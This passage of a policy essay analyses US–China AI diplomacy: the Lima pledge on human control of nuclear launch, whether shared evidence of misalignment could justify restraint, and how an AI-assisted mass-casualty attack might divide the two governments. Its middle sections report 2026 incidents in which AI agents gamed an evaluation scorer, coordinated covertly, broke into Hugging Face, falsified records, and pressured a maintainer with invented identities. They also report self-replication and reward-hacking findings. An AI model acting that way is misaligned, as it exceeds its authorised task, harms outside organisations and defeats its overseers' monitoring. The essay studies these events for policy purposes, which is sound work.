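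The pledge needed no inspectors for the same reason. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring matters because a state can gain by cheating. If automating the launch decision brings no advantage, a state that cheated would pay for the new system and get nothing from it, so the promise holds even if monitoring never detects anything.

That could change if one country's generals came to believe that an enemy strike could kill their leaders before anyone could respond. An automated launch system might then look like a large advantage, and the pledge would need monitoring that neither side has.

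The sentence also left out chips and China's growing nuclear arsenal, two subjects that had caused trouble elsewhere. Xi complained about export controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them, but they still made the pledge. Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to negotiate on nuclear weapons, and talks that resumed in November 2023 had stalled. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Beijing could accept some risk reduction without conceding anything on arms control.

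Even so, the sentence took about a year to negotiate. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan calls it "the lowest of low hanging fruit" but says he still had trouble persuading Beijing to agree. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he gives two reasons: Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The drawback for China was therefore diplomatic rather than military. Sullivan has an obvious interest in stressing the difficulty of his own achievement, but the refusal in Seoul suggests that Chinese agreement was not automatic.

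He does not explain why Beijing eventually agreed. The timing may have helped, since this was Biden's last meeting with Xi before Donald Trump returned to office, and China said in its readout that it wanted a smooth transition. A pledge that required few concessions would have been a convenient way for both leaders to end on good terms.

Earlier concern over Russia's nuclear threats may also have contributed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, connected it with the new line on human control. During the war in Ukraine, American officials had urged Beijing to tell Moscow that China opposed the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and Sullivan told The Wire China that Beijing did convey grave concerns. He doesn't link this to Lima. But both governments had recently had to think about a real risk of nuclear use, so it may go slightly too far to say the Lima statement had no trigger.

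### Can the pledge be widened?

Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. Sun (2026), a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, makes the most detailed proposals for what to do next in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He suggests that Washington and Beijing encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then take it to the United Nations. He would also extend it to other strategic weapons that play a large part in deterrence, though he leaves experts to define these in unofficial talks.

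Britain and France had already made the commitment, so among the recognised nuclear powers only Russia's agreement would add much, and Russia had resisted. China had an early chance to raise the matter when it chaired a meeting of P5 experts in Dubai less than three weeks after Lima. The meeting summary, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), describes a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines and does not mention AI.

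Widening the pledge to cover more decisions would be harder. Suppose a warning program reports with 95% confidence that a missile attack is under way and ranks three possible responses. The president has eight minutes to decide and picks the top-ranked one. A human made the decision, so the country has kept its Lima pledge, but software shaped what the president believed and which choices were available. The pledge does not require independent evidence or a minimum time to think.

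Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, and that both sides should consider AI's possible benefits. For instance, a program that recognised a faulty sensor reading could make war less likely. He wants the two countries to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, assess the risk at each one, and then look for red lines both could accept. This seems better than a general promise about human control, but it would require each side to reveal something about how its command system works, which is among the information governments guard most closely.

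Checking such limits would be harder still. Sullivan says inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but an algorithm's full abilities are difficult to discern even with access to it. An outsider could not easily tell whether a launch system required a human decision, and a software update could quickly remove the requirement. Sun expects secrecy and distrust to limit progress. He advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military talks, an approach that would probably produce more statements next.

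The Lima pledge changed what China was prepared to say in public, within months of its refusal in Seoul, but there is little evidence that it changed what either country builds. Critics can fairly say that it forbade something neither military was about to do.

### What followed in 2025

When a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan said he had no assurances. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming team to pick up the dialogue, but found it more hands-off about AI and not particularly interested.

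The Geneva channel lapsed, as did the State Department position behind it. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed, with no technical institution that had a stake in keeping it going. That may be part of the reason, but a new president who saw little need for the talks could probably have ended a better-staffed channel too.

Trade got most of the attention in 2025. Trump imposed tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods before backing down, and in the autumn China announced sweeping export controls on the rare earths used to make microchips. Sun reports that after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that year, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI, but he names no specific resulting measure. In 2026, ahead of the new AI dialogue, the Asia Society still counted the Lima statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. Sullivan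 dates the change in Washington's attitude to the spring of 2026, after Claude Mythos appeared.

### Are triggers necessary?

The two governments made no headway on loss of control over AI in Geneva, but six months later in Lima they agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. No AI disaster had happened in between. Some of the difference may be due to rank, since presidents can settle what their officials cannot. The rest seems to come from the subject, because both leaders already wanted human control over nuclear weapons, whereas the Chinese delegation in Geneva either did not believe in the danger the Americans described or did not trust their motive for raising it.

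Lima therefore shows that Washington and Beijing can reach the second step of the ladder, parallel statements, without a trigger event when the pledge doesn't require them to give up anything they want. It does not show whether they would accept a limit that required a sacrifice without such an event, because they have not tried. The long gap afterwards fits the view that cooperation stalls unless something alarms both governments, but the change of president would explain it just as well, and one case is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

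The statement could still matter after a future scare. In Kingdon's terms, it is a proposal already in the policy stream, and both governments have published its wording. If an accident involving AI and nuclear weapons opened a policy window, officials could start from that wording, though they would still have to write the rules for warning systems and decision support from scratch. They have no agreed wording on loss of control. New evidence could also make the most difference on that issue, if the Chinese officials in Geneva meant it when they called the danger theoretical.

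## Could shared evidence of dangerous misalignment justify restraint?

In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They had some grounds, because most of the evidence then came from contrived tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real organisations. An agent is a model that works through a long task with software tools and little supervision. All the models in these reports were American, which limits how persuasive the reports can be in Beijing.

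### What would persuade a sceptical government?

In a laboratory test, researchers put a model in an artificial situation to see whether it lies, cheats or resists shutdown. They can repeat the test with one detail changed, which helps them find the cause of the behaviour. But a sceptic can object that the researchers invented the situation, or that an AI company benefits from making its product look powerful.

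An incident with real systems is harder to dismiss as staged, especially if the victim confirms it. But it happens only once, and most of the evidence about its cause is in the developer's private records. The third kind of evidence is a failure that laboratories in both countries reproduce independently, each with its own staff and models. A government that distrusts its rival can believe this evidence because its own scientists produced it.

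To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous misalignment is a general problem with advanced AI, and a 90% chance that it comes from carelessness at a few American companies. An incident report from California is, say, twice as likely if the problem is general, so it should raise the official's 10% to about 18%. If a Chinese laboratory then finds the same behaviour in a Chinese model, which American carelessness could not explain, and that result is eight times as likely if the problem is general, the figure rises to 64%. An American official who blames Chinese carelessness would likewise need an American laboratory to find the behaviour in an American model.

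The cause of an AI model's misbehaviour matters more to a foreign government than the damage does. Chinese developers have the same problem if the cause is a training method that everyone uses, but may not if it is one company's mistake. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

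### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a software flaw into a break-in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

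The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for a general method to fool the automated scorer. They believed the scorer would check their work records for how they reached each answer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online.

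The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted answers that many of them already had, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized" but still wanted the solution. METR found that of 533 agents active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. They generally reasoned that the research into cheating would be useful and that they should help their peers. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

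OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI discovered the attack through a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. If a leading company can miss an attack by hundreds of its own agents for a week, the lack of similar reports from China is weak evidence about how Chinese models behave.

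A suspicious foreign government would notice the investigation's limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. They had so much material that they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5%, read most of it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently in small trials. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. Beijing would have to trust OpenAI's account because, unlike Washington, it could not ask the company for the originals.

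### The British and Anthropic incidents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July exercise that gave seven models a hacking challenge in 122 total runs. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

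Mythos 5 acted outside the task in nine of its 43 runs. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it hadn't told them to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI says the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed.

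After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, the company had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and kept going. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was not. An internal test model stopped when it realised that the company it had broken into was real.

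Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 in the British test. The two figures measure different things under very different conditions, so neither is good evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's count was also incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company later found a fourth incident that its search had missed.

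### Misalignment or badly run tests?

Sceptics blame the companies. VUB professor Ann Dooms argues that OpenAI's agents had no malicious intentions and operated within a system that was inadequate for scoring them and detecting what they did. She thinks that talking about AI as if it were human draws attention away from serious technical blunders. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing before the August investigations came out, pointed to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had been warned about a possible breakaway hacking incident. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim disclosed before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

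Anthropic also describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for a model that attacks a real company because its developer has told it that everything it can reach is part of a game, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well.

On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook example of misalignment. It argues that training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model comes to pursue success in ways its developers never wanted. OpenAI's later findings support this. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating became more common as training went on, and that the training then rewarded it.

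The Hugging Face attack was misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the agents pursued an aim that OpenAI did not intend, and often recognised that it was unintended. Poor test design explains why they had the opportunity and why so many got stuck, but not why they carried on. The sceptics are right that misalignment does not require malice. They may also be right about the remedy, since OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The company also says that its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been switched on.

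If ordinary precautions are enough, each country can adopt them without asking anything of the other. The case for bilateral restraint is stronger if those precautions stop working as models improve. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from IST, an American institute that studies technology and security, raises the possibility that the leading laboratories have crossed a shared capability threshold. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because only its newest model stopped unprompted, but the company warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. Opponents of restraint could cite this as evidence that better models will be safer. The British results are some evidence against that, because a very capable model behaved worst.

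### What Chinese researchers have found

Chinese scientists are already studying these dangers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published an evaluation of 18 Chinese and American models. It covered seven kinds of risk, including strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. For each, the lab set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line on deception and self-replication, but some models trained to reason at length crossed it. An update in early 2026 added tests of whether bad training in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in others.

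A Chinese official could use the 2025 results to argue for or against restraint. They show that Chinese models have some of the same warning signs as American ones, but also that none had reached an unacceptable level.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could make working copies of themselves without human help. The researchers had told the systems to do this, so the experiment measured an ability that would make loss of control worse, but did not show that any system would copy itself without being told to.

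The closest Chinese parallel to the American incidents involves ROME, an agent that researchers linked to Alibaba described in a technical paper at the end of 2025. During training, Alibaba's cloud security system flagged suspicious activity on the team's servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. They then matched the alerts to the agent's activity and concluded that, without being asked to, it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency.

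The account is plausible, since the team had little to gain from embarrassing its own employer's cloud service. But it takes up only a small part of a long paper on training agents, and no outside investigation comparable to METR's seems to have followed. It is stronger evidence than a rumour but weaker than the Hugging Face reports. It also doesn't reproduce the American incidents, because the agent did something different under different conditions.

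Researchers at Frontier Security, an American firm, said that Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from an isolated test environment. Beijing has as much reason to doubt an American firm's findings about a Chinese model as Washington would have if the roles were reversed. A Chinese laboratory could settle the matter by repeating the test.

### Does Beijing see the problem as its own?

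China takes loss of control seriously, at least in its policy documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control fits this language.

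These documents describe a hazard of AI in general. They don't say that a particular Chinese model might already be hard to control. An official can agree with everything in them and still believe that reckless American companies are the main source of danger. The summer's incidents make that belief easier to hold, because OpenAI and Anthropic published most of the evidence against themselves.

Chinese scientists seem closer to treating the problem as shared. In May 2026, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government research academy worked with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a common list of AI safety research priorities. One priority was finding tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Agreement among scientists on a research agenda doesn't necessarily change their governments' policies, but Xi's officials would ask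 Chinese scientists to interpret an incident.

This may seem less like an American problem over time. The same group put open-source models, many of them Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. If Chinese companies train agents in similar ways, they could have a similar incident within about a year, although it might never become public.

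### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer is the best-known case of scientific evidence leading governments to accept limits. In the usual account, scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, the discovery caused worldwide alarm, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible.

The delegates who negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol relied on predictions of ozone loss rather than on the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. By 1987 computer models predicted a gradual global loss, which the delegates discussed. Nobody had yet established what caused the Antarctic hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that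 the delegates deliberately did not discuss it. Scientists announced aircraft measurements linking the hole to chlorine about two weeks after the signing. The hole probably still helped the negotiations by alarming voters and ministers at home.

Stronger evidence helped tighten the limits on CFCs more than it helped create them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by around the end of the century. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

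DuPont and other American producers had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 they had already come out in favour of international limits. They expected new rules at home, and a treaty would bind their European competitors as well. DuPont also had the research capacity to develop substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices. Substitutes were not ready for most uses in 1987, so they can't fully explain the agreement, but companies had good reason to think they could develop them if regulation created a market.

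American officials also concluded that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost for the United States even if other countries did little, mainly because it would prevent many skin cancers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats this as a central reason for the treaty's success. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. China did not sign in 1987 but joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help pay for poorer ones to switch from CFCs.

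Nobody has a proven substitute that offers the military and commercial benefits of advanced AI without the danger, and a government that stops alone may fall behind its rival. An AI company might support a treaty that bound its foreign competitors, as DuPont did with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, but it would be giving up its main product without a replacement to sell.

The scientific preparation is easier to copy. About 150 scientists from several countries jointly assessed the ozone layer before the final negotiations, so the delegates argued less over whose numbers to believe. The United States and China could produce a similar assessment of misalignment before any disaster, and negotiators could use it if one happened.

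### Why sharing the evidence is risky

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on safety research. Cooperation may make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It may also reveal sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in software the two sides build together.

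Sharing the Hugging Face transcripts would carry several of these risks. To convince a sceptical Chinese scientist, OpenAI would have to hand over the agents' full reasoning and actions. Those records would also show how to break into a major technology company, how capable an unreleased model was, and perhaps something about how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI withheld some of this information from the public version of METR's findings, citing its intellectual property. A Chinese developer would have the same worries about sharing its records with Americans, and might also have to explain the disclosure to its own government.

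Some kinds of help reveal much less. Bucknall and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and each country was safer if the other's bombs did not go off by accident. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues favour joint work on verification methods and shared protocols. They are more cautious about tests for dangerous abilities such as weapons design, because those tests can contain sensitive information.

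The two countries could therefore exchange tests and keep the results private at first. American and Chinese scientists could, for example, agree on a harmless but unsolvable task and on what counts as cheating. Each side would run the task on its own best models in its own data centres, then tell the other only how often the models went outside their instructions and whether particular safeguards reduced the rate. Neither would have to reveal a working method of attack or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

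The weakness of this approach is that each side must believe the other's figures. A government could report a low rate to make its companies look responsible, or a high one to encourage its rival to slow down. But each government would also have its own result, which it would have no reason to doubt. If a Chinese laboratory found serious cheating in a Chinese model, Beijing would learn something important even if it thought the Americans were lying.

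### The five tests

| Test | The American incidents of 2026 | The same dangerous failure found by both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see it | Partly: the accounts are public, but most records are private | Yes, if each runs the test itself |
| Both explain it the same way | Doubtful | More likely, if they agree on the method in advance |
| It is severe enough | Probably not yet | Depends on what the models do |
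| Each believes its own systems could cause it | Stronger in Washington than in Beijing | Yes |
| A checkable measure is ready | Not for agreed limits | Not automatically |

The 2026 incidents fall furthest short on severity. They did little lasting damage compared with the disasters that might make a government give up an AI lead. Their implications for the future are more worrying, and one of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. But a military planner could conclude that such agents would be a powerful weapon for a government able to direct them, because hundreds of them organised themselves and broke into a well-defended company within days. The attack could therefore backfire in the way described earlier.

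The evidence persuaded OpenAI to pause part of the training of its newest models and delay its largest planned run while it improved security. OpenAI said this came at significant cost, and it acted without any promise from a Chinese company. This is a point in favour of acting alone when a company's own systems are at risk, but a company gives up much less by pausing temporarily to fix a known problem than by accepting a lasting limit.

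The last test depends on what the evidence shows. The 2026 incidents mostly support rules on containment, such as a ban on running a capable hacking agent without live monitoring. Both governments have reasons to want such a rule at home, so even with little trust between them, they could adopt it through parallel statements or compare how they test for compliance.

A limit on model capabilities would require stronger evidence. Laboratories in both countries would have to find that their models kept acting against instructions even with the best available monitoring and containment, and that the problem grew as the models improved. The Hugging Face incident can't show this, because OpenAI had left many of its protections off. Even with such evidence, negotiators would still have to solve the inspection problem.

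## Would an AI-enabled attack with mass casualties unite or divide the two countries?

This section considers an attack in which a group that no government controls uses AI to kill many people. The group might use a pathogen, a chemical, or a cyberattack that disables hospitals, power or water. No such attack appears to have happened yet. The AI in such an attack may do exactly what its user wants, unlike the misaligned agents of summer 2026, whose developers had to explain why their own products had broken into other people's systems.

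### Why both governments like to talk about terrorists

MacCarthy and Schonander recount that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Chinese state media present the subject similarly. In the China Daily article *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), Fred Teng, the president of an institute that works on US–China relations, lists AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological or chemical risks among dangers that "do not respect borders". Sullivan also begins his list of shared AI risks with terrorist organisations.

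AI-enabled attacks are easy for the two governments to discuss because neither has to admit a fault or give up a weapon. The two countries also have some experience fighting crime together. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that cooperation against drugs and online fraud had produced good results and could go further (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that as the two countries advance AI, it becomes easier for others to copy, and that preventing misuse is more feasible if both try.

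Agreement about terrorists is weak evidence that either country would slow AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump agreed to the incident channel and told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The two positions are consistent if the danger comes from the wrong people using AI.

### Could AI help a small group do this?

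*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In a working laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They were randomly split into two groups: 77 people got the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, and 76 got the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the methods.

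Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

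Anthropic's own tests suggest that AI could give attackers more help. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy, cites a company trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon, enough for Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards. But the participants only had to write plans. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed the company's threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a catastrophic weapon of a known type. With safeguards in place, the company still rates the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible".

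These findings are compatible. The laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so it probably understates what the best models can do today. It also shows that a good written answer may not be enough for a novice to complete the practical work.

The evidence on hacking is stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal seeking money who broke into a software supplier and copied login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Killing many people would be considerably harder than stealing data, because an attacker would have to disable something their lives depended on and keep it disabled.

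### Four earlier shocks

No past attack matches the hypothetical one, but four events show how governments have shared out blame after mass deaths.

| Event | Who got the blame | What governments agreed | How fast | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, March 1995 | The Aum Shinrikyo sect | Ratification of an existing ban on chemical weapons | Japan in six months, the United States and China in two years | The ban |
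| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda | US–China counter-terrorism talks and an FBI office in Beijing | Weeks to months | Some police contact, but no shared definition of a terrorist |
| Sarin attack at Ghouta, Syria, August 2013 | The Syrian government, according to Washington; rebels, according to Moscow | A US–Russian plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons | 24 days | Removal of the declared stockpile, but not an end to attacks |
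| COVID-19, from late 2019 | China, according to Washington; Beijing rejected this | No joint inquiry and no new bilateral controls | Never | The dispute over the virus's origin |

The Tokyo attack is the most similar case, because a sect with money and trained chemists made a weapon that most people associated with armies. It killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Japanese police raided the sect's buildings two days later, and no foreign government had a reason to defend it. The United States and China later accepted limits on their own chemical weapons by ratifying the ban on the same day in April 1997. But both had signed it in January 1993, before the attack, so the attack could at most have helped complete an existing agreement. Supporters of ratification in the US Senate cited Tokyo, while opponents replied that a treaty between states would not have stopped a sect.

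Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor in the spring of 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided. The September 11 attacks quickly gave them a common enemy. In 2002 Washington designated a Uyghur militant group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, as a terrorist organisation, as Beijing wanted. In 2020 Washington angered Beijing by removing the group from one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. A similar dispute could follow an AI-enabled attack if China asked American AI companies to cut off alleged terrorists whom Washington considered dissidents.

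Ghouta is the most encouraging case of cooperation despite disputed blame. The United States and Russia never agreed on who had fired the rockets, yet they agreed on a detailed plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Two conditions made this easier than an AI deal would be. The United States was threatening air strikes, which gave Russia and Syria a reason to hurry, and the weapons were Syria's, so neither the United States nor Russia had to give up any of its own. When sarin killed people in Syria again in 2017 and international investigators blamed the government, Russia blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

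COVID-19 killed far more people than the other three events combined, and relations got worse. In January 2020 Trump praised China's handling of the outbreak. By March he was calling it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army brought it to Wuhan. Each government had failures at home that were easier to explain by blaming the other. The United States had also withdrawn most of its disease-control staff from Beijing in the years before, which left fewer people there to check early reports. The trade war and an American election also contributed to the deterioration.

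In these four cases, the number of deaths was a poor predictor of cooperation. Whether one of the two governments was a suspect seems to matter much more, but the cases are few and were chosen for their prominence, so they can't establish a rule.

### An attack with an American closed model

Suppose five members of a doomsday sect release a modified pathogen in a crowded airport in Singapore. Within two months 30,000 people are dead, including thousands in the United States and thousands in China. Police find that the group used AI for much of its planning.

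In the first version, the sect used an American closed model, which runs on its developer's computers and which users can reach only through the developer's service. As *The Open-Weight Problem* explains, the developer can therefore see what people ask, flag suspicious patterns and add filters that users cannot remove by retraining the model. It could probably find the sect's conversations within days, ban its accounts and block similar requests.

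However, the conversations would be held in the United States, and Beijing would see only what the company and the US government chose to show it, while Chinese citizens were dying of a disease that an American product had helped create. The first clues might also be wrong. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a customer's access key and used it against other targets for about three weeks, so the account holder may not be involved. The company also warns that a sophisticated operation no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. Investigators who found expert-level work might suspect a state, because until recently few others could have done it.

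Joint controls are still fairly plausible in this version. Washington would have its own reasons to make companies check who their users are, and it could share the warning signs with China without handing over the model. Both countries could also screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, which would make another attack harder whichever model the attackers used. These measures would do little to reduce the American lead, so fewer people in Washington would oppose them.

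### An attack with a Chinese open-weight model

In the second version, the sect downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and ran it on rented computers. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and users can often remove their safeguards easily, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The developer would have no record of the sect's questions. It also could not withdraw the model, because nobody can recall released weights (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

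After an attack that killed 30,000 people, American officials would probably use evidence of weaker safeguards in Chinese models to accuse Beijing of arming terrorists. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Washington was already considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, according to *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel).

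Beijing would also be able to argue that the attackers had removed the safeguards themselves, and that the White House's 2025 AI plan had praised open models, as had many American businesses. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The two governments could easily end up blaming each other, as they did over COVID-19.

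One advantage of the second version over the first is that the weights are public, so Chinese and American scientists could test exactly the same model, with and without its safeguards, and neither side would have to trust the other's copy. The tests would give them good evidence about what the model could have told the sect, although their evidence about what the sect asked would be poor.

They would then have to decide whether the attack would have failed without the AI. If AI multiplies a group's chance of success by R, and never causes a group to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, then the share of successful groups that needed it is 1 − 1/R. At the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42, that is about 30%. The share passes one half only when R is above 2. The estimate is for a typical laboratory task with older models, so it does not apply directly to a real attack. But it shows that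 a Chinese official could argue in good faith that the sect would probably have succeeded anyway, and an American official with a higher estimate of R could honestly disagree.

Beijing might restrict open-weight models even while rejecting blame for the attack. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far judged the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies users and investors, and they undercut expensive American rivals. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's judgment, since the state already watches its domestic internet closely, but he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might. An attack that killed thousands of Chinese people would presumably give Beijing at least as strong a reason to act.

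China is already developing a policy to control the release of open-weight AI models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a system in which companies could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. An attack could speed up this policy, but public American accusations could delay it, because new restrictions would then look like an admission of guilt.

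Attackers might use more than one AI model. Anthropic found a China-based defence researcher using Claude alongside another model on an internal network. If attackers used both an American and a Chinese model, each government could blame the other's model, and each would have some evidence.

### When suspicion falls on a government

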